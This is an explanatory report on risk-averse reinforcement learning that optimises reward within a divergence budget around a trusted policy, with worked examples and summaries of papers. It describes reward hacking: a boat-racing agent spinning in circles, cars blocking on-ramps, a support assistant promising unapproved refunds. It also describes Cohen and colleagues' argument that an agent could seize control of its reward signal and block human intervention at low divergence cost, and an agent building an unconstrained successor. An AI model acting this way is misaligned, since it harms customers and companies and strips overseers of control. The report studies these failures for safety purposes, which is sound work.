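# Risk-averse and worst-case reinforcement learning: optimising reward within a divergence budget around a trusted policy

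## Improving on a trusted policy when the reward may be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and training shifts it towards actions that bring more reward. Designers write the reward by hand or fit it to people's judgments, but it is usually an imperfect measure of what they want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a program for a boat-racing game that spun in circles picking up power-ups instead of following the track. Optimising an imperfect reward hard enough can leave a program worse than it was before training.

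One remedy for a reward that may be wrong is to start from behaviour that people already trust and let training raise the reward only within a set statistical distance of that behaviour, called the divergence budget. Related methods deal with scarce data, wrong models of the environment and rare disasters. They share much of the mathematics, so it is easy to choose one meant for a different problem.

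### A support assistant with three answers

Suppose a company uses a language model as its support assistant, and customers rate each reply. When a customer asks about a late parcel, the assistant has three possible answers. It can give the standard answer, which points to the help page, or a careful answer, for which it looks up the parcel. It can also game the rating by promising a refund that nobody has approved, which delights the customer for a day but then costs the company a lot of money.

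| Answer | Probability before training | Rating | Worth to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 0.199 | 1 | 1 |
| Games the rating | 0.001 | 3 | −10 |

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The table shows the base policy, the fixed policy from which we measure all distances (papers on language models call it the reference policy). It may differ from the trusted policy, which is the one people rely on. If the company trained the assistant to imitate its human staff, the trusted policy is the staff's behaviour, and the base policy is the assistant's copy of it, whose quality is uncertain.

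The rating is the proxy reward, the number that training optimises. The answer's worth to the company is the true reward, which we usually can't observe during training. On average, the base policy earns a proxy reward of 0.202 and a true reward of 0.199 − 0.010 = 0.189. Optimising the rating without a limit produces a policy that always gives the third answer, which has a rating of 3 and a true reward of −10.

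### Decisions that follow one another

The assistant's episode ends after one choice. Most of the theory covers longer problems, which researchers model as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. For a simulated insulin pump, the state is the patient's glucose level, the action is a dose, and the transition probabilities describe how the body responds.

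A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along one run, and a policy's value is its expected return. The occupancy measure records where a policy spends its discounted time. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it as

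$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big],$$

where π is the policy and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. A pump that holds glucose in the healthy range for ten steps and never again has, at γ = 0.9, a healthy share of 65%, because the early steps weigh so much. With the same normalisation, a policy's value is the sum over all states and actions of occupancy times reward.

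The occupancy measure for the assistant is just the probabilities of the three answers, but for the pump it also reflects which states the patient reaches. If a policy gives slightly less insulin at every step, its actions stay close to the base policy's, but the patient can still drift far outside the healthy range.

### When a proxy fails

Skalse and colleagues asked when optimising a proxy is safe regardless of the path the optimiser takes. They call a pair of rewards hackable if the rewards rank some two policies in opposite orders. In their example, a household robot earns a true reward of 1 for each of three rooms it cleans. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but earns less true reward. If the proxy counts the attic and bedroom, the two rewards never rank two choices of rooms in strictly opposite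 orders.

That second case depends on the robot's policies being deterministic. Skalse and colleagues proved that once policies may choose at random, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them is constant or the two rank all policies identically. This is because value is linear in the occupancy measure. When the gradients of two linear functions point in different directions, there is always some direction that raises one function and lowers the other, and random choice lets a policy shift its occupancy measure slightly in any direction.

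So some restriction on the policies is unavoidable. A divergence budget is one, and it can limit how far the policy moves in a bad direction. It does not make a proxy unhackable in this strict sense, because small moves in every direction remain possible within the budget.

The strict definition counts a proxy as hackable even if optimising it would never do significant harm. Laidlaw and colleagues give a more practical definition, which this report uses from here on. Reward hacking means optimising the proxy so that the true reward falls below what the base policy achieves. To exclude silly cases, they also require the proxy to correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The rating meets this requirement, with a correlation of about 0.62.

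Their traffic simulation shows the same pattern at a larger scale. A few automated cars drive among human drivers, the proxy reward is average speed, and the true reward is the negative of total commuting time. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speed comes with lower total commuting time. A policy trained only on speed parked its cars across the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic moving freely but blocked everyone trying to join it. Its true return was about −57,400, compared with −2,280 for the base policy.

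Human drivers almost never stop on an on-ramp for good, so nobody choosing average speed as a measure would have considered that case. This is an example of distributional shift, in which a policy moves into situations that were rare when people designed its reward, gathered its data or made its estimates. The same can happen with the assistant. If the company had compared ratings with real outcomes on 500 answers from the base policy, it would have had about a 61% chance of finding no gamed answers, and on such a sample the rating is a perfect proxy for the real outcome.

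A learned reward has the same weakness. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) fitted a reward model to human comparisons of texts, then trained a language model to score well on it. They warn that a reward model fitted to the original model's text becomes unreliable once the policy writes very different text. One remedy is to keep collecting labels as the policy changes, which they did for summaries.

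Fresh labels do not help when the labellers' own judgments are the flawed proxy. Even with a penalty on divergence, the model trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences in 71% of cases on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. The labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, respectively, probably because checking for copying is a quick way to check for accuracy. This was probably not reward hacking in the sense above, since the authors judged 26 of 30 of its Reddit summaries accurate, against 6 of 30 from the untuned model.

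### Four measures of distance

Write π(x) for the probability of outcome x under the trained policy and π₀(x) for its probability under the base policy. Their quotient π(x)/π₀(x) is the probability ratio, and the usual measures are different ways of summarising it:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\left(\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}-1\right)$$

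$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_0)=\tfrac12\sum_x|\pi(x)-\pi_0(x)|$$

$$M(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\max_x\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

The first is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio under the trained policy. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat (one bit is about 0.69 nats). The chi-squared divergence is the average ratio under the trained policy, minus one. Total variation is the amount of probability moved between outcomes; some papers omit the factor ½ and get values twice as large. M is the largest probability ratio.

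The next table applies them to four policies for the assistant. The second policy shifts moderately, to 0.60 standard, 0.39 careful and 0.01 gamed.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Total variation | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.202 | 0.189 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Moderate shift | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 10 |
| Always careful | 1 | 1 | 1.61 | 4.03 | 0.80 | 5.03 |
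| Always games | 3 | −10 | 6.91 | 999 | 0.999 | 1000 |

Which policy is farther from the base depends on the measure, because the measures differ in how much weight they give a rare outcome. By the first three, the moderate shift is much closer to the base than the always-careful policy. By the largest ratio, it is twice as far, because it makes the gamed answer ten times as likely. That answer contributes only a fifth of the moderate shift's KL divergence.

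General inequalities connect them. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, treat KL as one member of a family of divergences, indexed by a number called the order, that never decrease as the order rises. KL has order 1, ln(1 + χ²) has order 2, and the logarithm of the largest ratio has order infinity. Hence

$$\mathrm{KL}\le\ln(1+\chi^2)\le\ln M .$$

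A cap on the largest ratio therefore also caps the other two, but a cap on KL alone does not cap the largest ratio. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of KL/2.

KL is not symmetric. If the two policies were swapped, the value in the always-careful row would be infinite, because the base policy gives standard answers that the trained policy never gives. In the direction used here, KL is infinite whenever the trained policy does something to which the base policy gives probability zero, so any finite budget forbids such an action. Language models seldom rule out bad answers this way, because they typically give every string of text some positive probability. A bad answer then adds only a finite amount to the KL, and optimisation may still make it more likely if its reward is high enough.

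### A cap or a price

There are two ways to write the problem. With r̃ for the proxy reward and D for whichever divergence the designer has chosen, the first sets a cap B:

$$\text{maximise }\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\le B .$$

The second charges a price β, the penalty coefficient, for each unit of divergence:

$$\text{maximise }\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r]-\beta\, D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

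If a policy solves the second problem and has divergence B, it also solves the first problem with B as the cap. Any policy with higher proxy reward and no more divergence would score higher on the penalised objective, which is impossible because the original policy maximises it.

Finding the KL penalty that matches a given cap takes slightly more work. For a single decision, the expected reward is linear in the probabilities and KL is convex, so the best attainable proxy reward is a concave function of the budget, and each further nat adds no more reward than the one before. The matching penalty coefficient β is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. It equals the slope of that curve at the budget B, which is the extra proxy reward per nat from a small increase in the budget. When the budget is large enough to admit an unrestricted optimum, the slope and β are both zero. For the assistant,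 this happens at 6.91 nats, so raising the KL cap further has no effect.

With KL as the divergence and β above zero, the solution has a closed form,

$$\pi_\beta(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{\tilde r(x)/\beta},$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Ziegler and colleagues give this as the best policy under a KL constraint, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that it is the only maximiser of the penalised objective when rewards have an upper bound. His proof rewrites the objective, for any policy π, as β ln Z − β KL(π‖π_β). Every other policy falls short of the best score by exactly β times its divergence from π_β. As β grows the solution returns to the base policy; as β shrinks the proxy takes over, and for the assistant the gamed answer gains weight as e^{3/β} against e^{1/β} for the careful one. At β = 0 the base policy drops out of the objective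 altogether.

In actual training, a fixed penalty weight β behaves differently from a fixed divergence budget. With β fixed, the policy's distance from the trusted policy can vary, and it depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the solution as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues therefore normalised their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the base model's text, but still found that runs with the same β and different random seeds could end at quite different distances.

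For some experiments they therefore set a target KL and adjusted β to reach it. After each step, their controller takes the relative gap between the measured KL and the target, clips it to ±20%, and changes β by a tenth of the result, so β moves by at most 2% per step. The targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text, over continuations of about 24 tokens (words or pieces of words). For summaries they fixed β at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts. In both cases they controlled the average KL over prompts, so a policy can stay on target overall while moving very far on a few prompts.

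### Where the idea came from

The oldest strand of this research deals with chance outcomes. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, replaced expected reward with its certain equivalent, the sure amount that a decision-maker with a constant attitude to risk would accept instead of the gamble, and gave procedures for maximising it. In 2006 Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, studied a controller that can freely rescale a system's natural transition probabilities but incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the new ones and the old. He wanted tractable mathematics and did not consider wrong rewards. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, fine-tuned generators of melodies and molecules with a KL penalty towards a fixed pre-trained copy, partly because hand-made rewards "cannot be fully trusted". Ziegler and colleagues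 applied the penalty to a language model of 774 million parameters, with a reward learned from human comparisons. The best score in the KL-penalised problem, β ln Z, is Howard and Matheson's certain equivalent of the base policy's proxy reward, calculated for a decision-maker who likes risk. Dymetman notes that some recent work on training models to reason drops the penalty as needlessly conservative.

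### Four things that can be wrong

A divergence budget addresses one kind of error, a wrong reward. The company knows how customers rate each answer, but the third answer's rating doesn't match its worth.

Even when the reward is right, there can be too little data. Suppose the company may not experiment on customers and has only last month's logs, in which two careful answers to a rare question both did well. Two successes are weak evidence, and an optimiser that compares thousands of such averages will tend to pick the lucky ones. The usual remedy is pessimism, which scores each action by a cautious estimate that is lower when there is less evidence. Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish this problem of limited data coverage from their own problem of a faulty reward, although the algorithms look alike.

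The model of the environment may also be wrong. For example, the company might train its assistant on simulated customers who never write back angrily, though real ones do. Robust Markov decision processes address this case by looking for the policy that does best in the worst environment of a stated set.

Finally, even when everything is known correctly, a policy with a good average can still produce a rare disaster. The base policy's average reward is 0.189, but one customer in a thousand receives the false promise, which carries a penalty of 10. Risk measures such as CVaR, the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, give that customer extra weight.

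These tools can fail completely when applied to the wrong error. Even the most risk-averse optimiser will game the ratings if it is given them as its reward, because a policy that always games them gets a 3 every time and so has no bad tail. A robust method will do the same if customers in every environment in its set believe the false promise of a refund. A pessimistic method might avoid the gamed answer while the log is small and contains few examples of it, but a log of a million answers contains about a thousand, which confirm the high rating. A divergence budget also fails against errors it does not address, such as a fault in the base policy. With the budget at zero, one customer in a thousand still gets the false promise.

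## Choosing the base policy

A good base policy must behave acceptably by itself, because a divergence budget leaves its faults in place. It must also give some probability to the improvements the designer wants and almost none to the outcomes the designer fears.

The base policy must give positive probability to every output that the trained policy may produce, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) assumes. The size of that probability also matters, because making an outcome certain takes ln(1/p) nats of divergence if the base policy gives it probability p. For the support assistant, always giving the careful answer would require 13.8 nats instead of 1.61 if the base policy gave that answer one time in a million. Always making the false promise would require 20.7 nats instead of 6.9 if the base policy made it one time in a billion. A designer wants the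 improvement to require much less divergence than the disaster, so that the budget can be set between the two amounts.

### Rules, records and imitators

Engineers can write the base policy by hand, for example as a rule that sets an insulin dose from the current glucose level. They can inspect such a rule and know what it does in every state. But if the rule picks a single dose for each glucose level, every other dose has probability zero, and no finite KL budget allows any change.

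The engineers therefore have to add randomness, ideally with most of it on doses close to the recommended one. Suppose instead that there are ten doses and they spread the randomness evenly, so that the rule gives the recommended dose with probability 0.91 and each of the others with probability 0.01. Always giving a slightly higher dose then uses ln 100, or 4.6 nats, of the divergence budget, the same as always giving a lethal one. A uniform base policy is the worst case, since it carries no information about which actions are good. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) notes that the KL penalty then reduces, up to a constant, to entropy regularisation, which is a bonus for acting randomly.

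Records of human behaviour contain judgments that are hard to write as rules, but people differ in what they do. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) points out that staying close to recorded behaviour is too conservative when that behaviour is both random and suboptimal, because the trained policy can't settle on the better of the actions people tried. If half the doctors on a ward prescribe one drug and half another, always prescribing the better one uses ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of the divergence budget per decision. Over 100 decisions that comes to 69 nats, even though the policy never does anything unusual. One response is to use the base policy only in some states. Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez, in *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing Policy Regularization*, test state by state whether to rely on a previously learned policy or on new experience.

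Records also give no probabilities for unrecorded situations. A model trained to imitate people fills this gap, and most work on language models uses one as the base policy. Researchers disagree about whether a very capable imitator would be safe even without further training. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that a flexible model which predicts human decisions well should recover the planning process behind them, and so may contain a planner of its own. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to six arguments of this kind and conclude that advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause human extinction. But their conclusion doesn't cover an imitator that is then trained on reward. Reward training searches through the imitator's rare outputs for ones that score well, and these may be things that no human would do.

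### Close to the copy, far from the person

Suppose the company's staff give the standard answer 80% of the time and the careful answer 20% of the time, and never promise a refund that nobody has approved. The assistant copies them almost exactly, but in one reply out of a thousand it promises an unapproved refund instead of giving the careful answer. The usual measure of imitation, KL(staff ‖ assistant), is only 0.001 nats, which indicates an excellent copy. But KL(assistant ‖ staff) is infinite, because the assistant sometimes makes a promise that the staff never make.

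Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove the general point with a two-action example. Take any small number ε. The trusted policy τ never takes the second action, while the base policy π₀ and the trained policy π both take it with probability ε/2. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=0,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\tau\|\pi_0)=-\ln(1-\varepsilon/2)<\varepsilon,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\tau)=\infty .$$

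Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, by which two points that are both near a third must be near each other. KL divergence does not. Splitting the logarithm shows where the extra distance comes from:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\tau)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)+\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi_0(x)}{\tau(x)}\right].$$

The budget limits the first term. The second measures how much the imitator overestimates the person's probabilities, averaged over what the trained policy does. Imitation training uses examples of human behaviour, so it reduces the error averaged over that behaviour, KL(τ‖π₀). It does little to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of something people never do, and optimising for reward can then make that action much more likely.

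A bound in the other direction, on KL(π₀‖τ), would help. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) proves one for a form of behaviour cloning, which fits a policy directly to demonstrations. Its imitator mixes the observed frequencies with a default distribution, and the bound shrinks as a state appears more often in the demonstrations. Such a bound is finite only if the demonstrator gives some probability to every action the imitator might take, so it doesn't apply to staff who never make the false promise. It also averages the error over the imitator's behaviour, whereas the second term above averages it over the trained policy's behaviour.

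### The price of a simple switch

Cohen and colleagues show that better imitation doesn't solve the problem, even for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour. This imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction in which every program that could generate the data starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits. As the imitator observes human actions, it gives more weight to the programs that predicted them well. Its prediction, written ξ, is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

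The theorem measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that computes a function or number, or recognises an event. Let U be the utility function the agent maximises, such as the sum of its rewards, and let h be the history so far. Suppose an event E has just happened for the first time, and pick any target value v below the best achievable value. Then there is a policy π that scores above v and satisfies

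$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\xi)<\Delta\ \text{bits},\qquad \Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+d .$$

The constant d covers a small amount of code, for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. In nats the bound is about 0.69Δ. (The printed theorem divides Δ by log 2, but the proof gives the bound in bits as written here.)

The proof has four steps.

1. Search through the possible policies for one that scores above v, and call it π*. The program that does this needs the utility function and the product vξ(h).
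2. Take any program in the imitator's collection and modify it so that it makes its usual predictions until E happens, and from then on predicts that the person will follow π*. The modified program is at most Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the original.
3. Until E first happens, the two programs make identical predictions. No amount of data can have favoured one over the other, so the ratio of their weights hasn't changed.
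4. Every program has such a modified twin. When E happens, the twins together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, so the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that π* gives it. The log ratio is therefore never above Δ bits, and neither is its average, the KL divergence.

Using a different divergence measure wouldn't close the gap by itself, because the last step bounds every probability ratio and not only the average. The largest ratio is at most 2^Δ, so ln M and ln(1 + χ²) are also below 0.69Δ. A limit on total variation does even worse, as Cohen and colleagues also prove.

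Suppose Δ is 200 bits, roughly the length of 25 characters of text. Switching to a near-optimal policy then uses at most 139 nats of the divergence budget. Language-model researchers set far smaller budgets for one short text, but the theorem concerns the agent's whole life. An agent allowed 0.01 nats per action would accumulate enough after about 14,000 actions, since imitating the base policy uses none of the budget. It can therefore behave like a person until something simple and new happens, then use its entire budget on the switch.

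Whether this is dangerous depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could get the highest possible reward for ever by taking control of the reward signal and preventing people from intervening. If that is the only way to get a near-maximal reward, and the agent is clever enough to find it, the theorem implies that this behaviour uses at most Δ bits of the divergence budget, even if the people in the training data would never do it.

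More data helps very little. The proof doesn't depend on how many human actions the imitator has seen. Extra data only means that more of the simple events have already happened, so the next new one may take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof relies on the fact that "it is now step T" is an event that happens only once, and there is always a later step whose number is simple to describe.

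Powers of two give a rough idea of how fast the divergence needed for the switch grows with experience. After a billion steps, the next power of two is at most another billion steps away, and its exponent, 30, takes about five bits to write down. After a billion billion steps, the exponent is 60, which takes about six bits, so squaring the amount of experience adds roughly one bit, or 0.69 nats, to the divergence. The term K(vξ(h)) also depends on the history, but the designer of the escape can choose v to make the product simple. For a history with a probability of about 2^−n, the term is roughly the number of bits needed to write n, plus a few for precision. If n is a billion, writing it takes some 30 to 40 bits.

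The theorem does not prove that a budget below Δ is safe, because a bad policy with a smaller divergence may exist. It also does not apply directly to any real system, because Solomonoff induction is not computable. Cohen and colleagues treat Solomonoff induction as a model of extremely careful, open-minded prediction, and argue that a problem with it is a warning about systems that approach it. They compare the result with self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

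### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, with the untuned model as the base policy. The model wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and each episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. The researchers trained only the teacher, rewarding it when a small sentiment classifier rated the student's reply as positive.

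In their attempts, a constant penalty per token was either too weak to restrain the agent once it found a high-scoring strategy or so strong that the agent couldn't learn at all. They therefore designed the network to obey a fixed total budget for the whole episode. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it collected much less reward than the others.

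The 20-nat teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5 points, so a conversation in which both sides stay silent brings a steady reward. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more exchanges into the transcript. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, because after several empty turns Mixtral itself gives another one a high probability, and continuing adds almost no divergence. The 10-nat budget was too small for the change of spacing or complete silence, but the teacher used nearly all of it moving in that direction.

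GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The figures show how often it preferred the first teacher in each pair, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat teacher against base model | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10-nat teacher against base model | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20-nat teacher against 10-nat teacher | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

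These budgets are tight by the standard of earlier work. Ziegler and colleagues allowed up to 10 nats for continuations of about 24 tokens, around ten times as much per token as the 10-nat teacher had over its transcript. But the budget per token is a poor guide to the teacher's behaviour. When Cohen and colleagues halved it by doubling the episode to 512 tokens with the same total budget, empty replies stayed about as frequent for the 10-nat teacher and became more frequent for the 20-nat one. Switching to empty replies uses up divergence only once, and a longer conversation gives the teacher more time to benefit from the switch. Cohen and colleagues conclude that practitioners should consider the total budget rather than the budget per token.

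There is weaker evidence that the imitation is at fault, and not just the size of the budget. A policy within 20 nats of real teachers could make a one-in-485-million habit certain, so the 20-nat result alone proves little. For 10 nats the corresponding figure is one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. They infer that their agent is probably more than 10 nats from real teachers, but this depends on guesses about human conversations, which nobody measured. The 10-nat teacher was also only partly silent, and raising a one-in-22,000 habit to half of all conversations takes as little as 4.3 nats.

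Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment also leaves one step of the theoretical argument untested. The theorem relies on near-optimal policies being simple because a short program can search for them. Silence is probably optimal for this reward, but it would be simple even if it weren't. The experiment does support the more modest claim that reward training can push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, and that continuing the pattern then adds little divergence because the imitator itself gives it high probability.

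### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy, which they take from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. A Bayesian imitator averages its models of the person. The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it:

$$\nu_\alpha(a\mid h)=\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_\alpha(h)}\nu(a\mid h).$$

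The imitator finds the plausible set by ranking the models by their current weight. A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, so a smaller α admits more models. When the models in the set disagree, the lowest probabilities they give each action add up to less than one. With the leftover probability, the imitator asks the person to choose.

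Suppose three models of the company's staff are plausible.

| | Standard | Careful | False promise | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | – |
| Model B | 0.78 | 0.219 | 0.001 | – |
| Model C | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0 | – |
| Minimum | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.03 |

An equal average of the three would still make the false promise once in 3,000 replies, and an optimiser could increase that rate. If the base policy instead uses the minimum of the three probabilities, the promise has zero probability, so no policy within a finite KL budget can make it.

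The guarantee follows in one line. If the trusted policy τ is in the plausible set, then ν_α(a|h) ≤ τ(a|h) for every action, and hence

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\nu_\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi}{\nu_\alpha}\right]\ge\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi}{\tau}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\tau).$$

Every policy within a given budget of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within the same budget of the person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true policy stays in the plausible set at all times, provided α is below δ times the imitator's initial weight on the true policy. The proof assumes that the true policy is among the imitator's models, and the designer has to estimate its initial weight. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

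The drawback is that the agent must sometimes refuse to act. If the leftover probability is 5% at every token, an imitator has only a 0.6% chance of finishing a 100-token reply without asking. An optimiser that never asks uses at least −ln 0.95, or about 0.05 nats, of its divergence budget per token, which adds up to about 5 nats over the reply. If the plausible models have no action in common, every policy that always acts has infinite divergence.

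Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the asking probabilities have a finite sum, so requests become rarer, but the decline can be slow. If the probability at step t were t^−0.4, the sum would be finite, but the agent would still ask about 6,600 questions in its first million steps. The results were more encouraging in their toy example, where an imitator with about half a million possible models learned to pass on the tastes of three fussy travel clients to a restaurant team. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of about 487 questions per run, on roughly 4% of the occasions when a client needed a recommendation, and no client quit.

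### Objections and partial substitutes

The pessimistic imitator also limits what the agent can achieve. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objects that the plan works only until someone wants the AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another argues that if past rewards are enough to judge a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. But rewards may generalise further than behaviour, because a person can sensibly reward a won chess game or a cure for malaria without being able to produce, or even recognise, the steps that lead to it. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this, and claim only a route to non-catastrophic, decently superhuman performance.

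The larger obstacle is computation. Nobody knows how to search the full set of plausible models, and Cohen and colleagues had no tractable version to test. They suggest that an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, might be a step in the right direction. But they are reluctant to rely on one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant explanations of the person's behaviour. If every member makes the same mistake, taking the minimum across them won't correct it. The memory and computation needed to train an ensemble may be less of a barrier than they were. *POETS* (2026) trains an ensemble of language-model policies with about as much of both as ordinary reward training. However, it explores by picking a member at random, whereas a pessimistic imitator would take the minimum.

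*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025), which addresses hidden sabotage, describes the practical method closest to the pessimistic imitator. The method uses several models, some of which may be malicious, and returns an answer only when enough of them could plausibly have produced it. In each round, it draws a candidate answer from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability that depends on the lowest probabilities the models give it. If it accepts no candidate within R rounds, it abstains. With one round, and only one model assumed safe, it outputs each answer with exactly the minimum probability that any of the models gives it, which is the pessimistic imitator's rule applied to whole answers from a fixed group of models.

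The risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, where s is the number of models the user assumes to be safe. In a test with 30 image prompts, where one of three sources hid a credit card number in its images, the method never returned a tampered image, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. This was an easy case, because the malicious source put all its probability on a single image. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between ordinary language models may shrink exponentially with the length of the answer, so the method could abstain almost every time on long text. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) avoids abstention by choosing among the rejected candidates when every round fails. Using this version as the base policy would remove the option of asking for help, which the containment proof depends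 on.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) keeps the human help but drops the imitator and the divergence budget. Its agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward of −L is possible. After long experience of good rewards, the agent can gain little by trying anything new and could lose a great deal. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor. The paper proves that if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), for a constant C, the agent is never the first to bring about the event E. If the mentors are short programs, the agent never takes an action that all of them would avoid.

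Caution has drawbacks here as well. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L required, and the upper bound on the expected number of safety handovers grows in proportion to L. The agent is also not computable, and it avoids harmless new events along with harmful ones. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without its constraints, and that a mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

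## What a KL budget limits and what it lets through

Most work on language models uses KL divergence to measure distance from the base policy. KL is also the easiest measure to analyse, because the best policy for any penalty weight has a simple formula.

### The best policy at a given price

Recall that the best policy under a KL penalty, π_β, multiplies each base probability by e^{r̃(x)/β} and divides by the total, Z. To see why, write out the logarithm in any policy's divergence from π_β:

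$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\beta)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r]+\ln Z .$$

The penalised objective is therefore highest where this divergence is zero, where it equals β ln Z. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory, so x can be a long sequence as well as a single answer.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior, e^{r̃/β} as the evidence and π_β as the posterior. The support assistant's prior odds are 199 to 1 in favour of the careful answer over the gamed one. The gamed answer is rated 2 points higher, which multiplies its odds by e^{2/β}. At β = 1 that factor is 7.4, and the odds in favour of the careful answer fall to 27 to 1. At β = 0.5 the factor is 55, and they fall to 3.6 to 1. Below β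 ≈ 0.38 the gamed answer becomes more likely than the careful one.

Korbak and colleagues wanted this reading mainly because a language model trained on reward alone does best by always producing the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly. The penalty preserves some variety. But under the Bayesian reading, every point of reward provides the same amount of evidence, set by the coefficient β, whether the model earned it by looking up the parcel or by making a false promise. They acknowledge that a reward model is always a proxy, and that their view offers limited guidance on settings such as β.

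The penalty may not preserve variety either, because the formula gives the best of all possible policies, which a real network may be unable to represent. Dymetman shows this with sequences of three tokens that count as correct if the first and last match. As β shrinks, the ideal policy approaches the base policy restricted to the nine correct sequences. His trained policy chose each token based only on the previous one, so it could not generally match the third token to the first. At β = 0.1, it produced one sequence 97% of the time.

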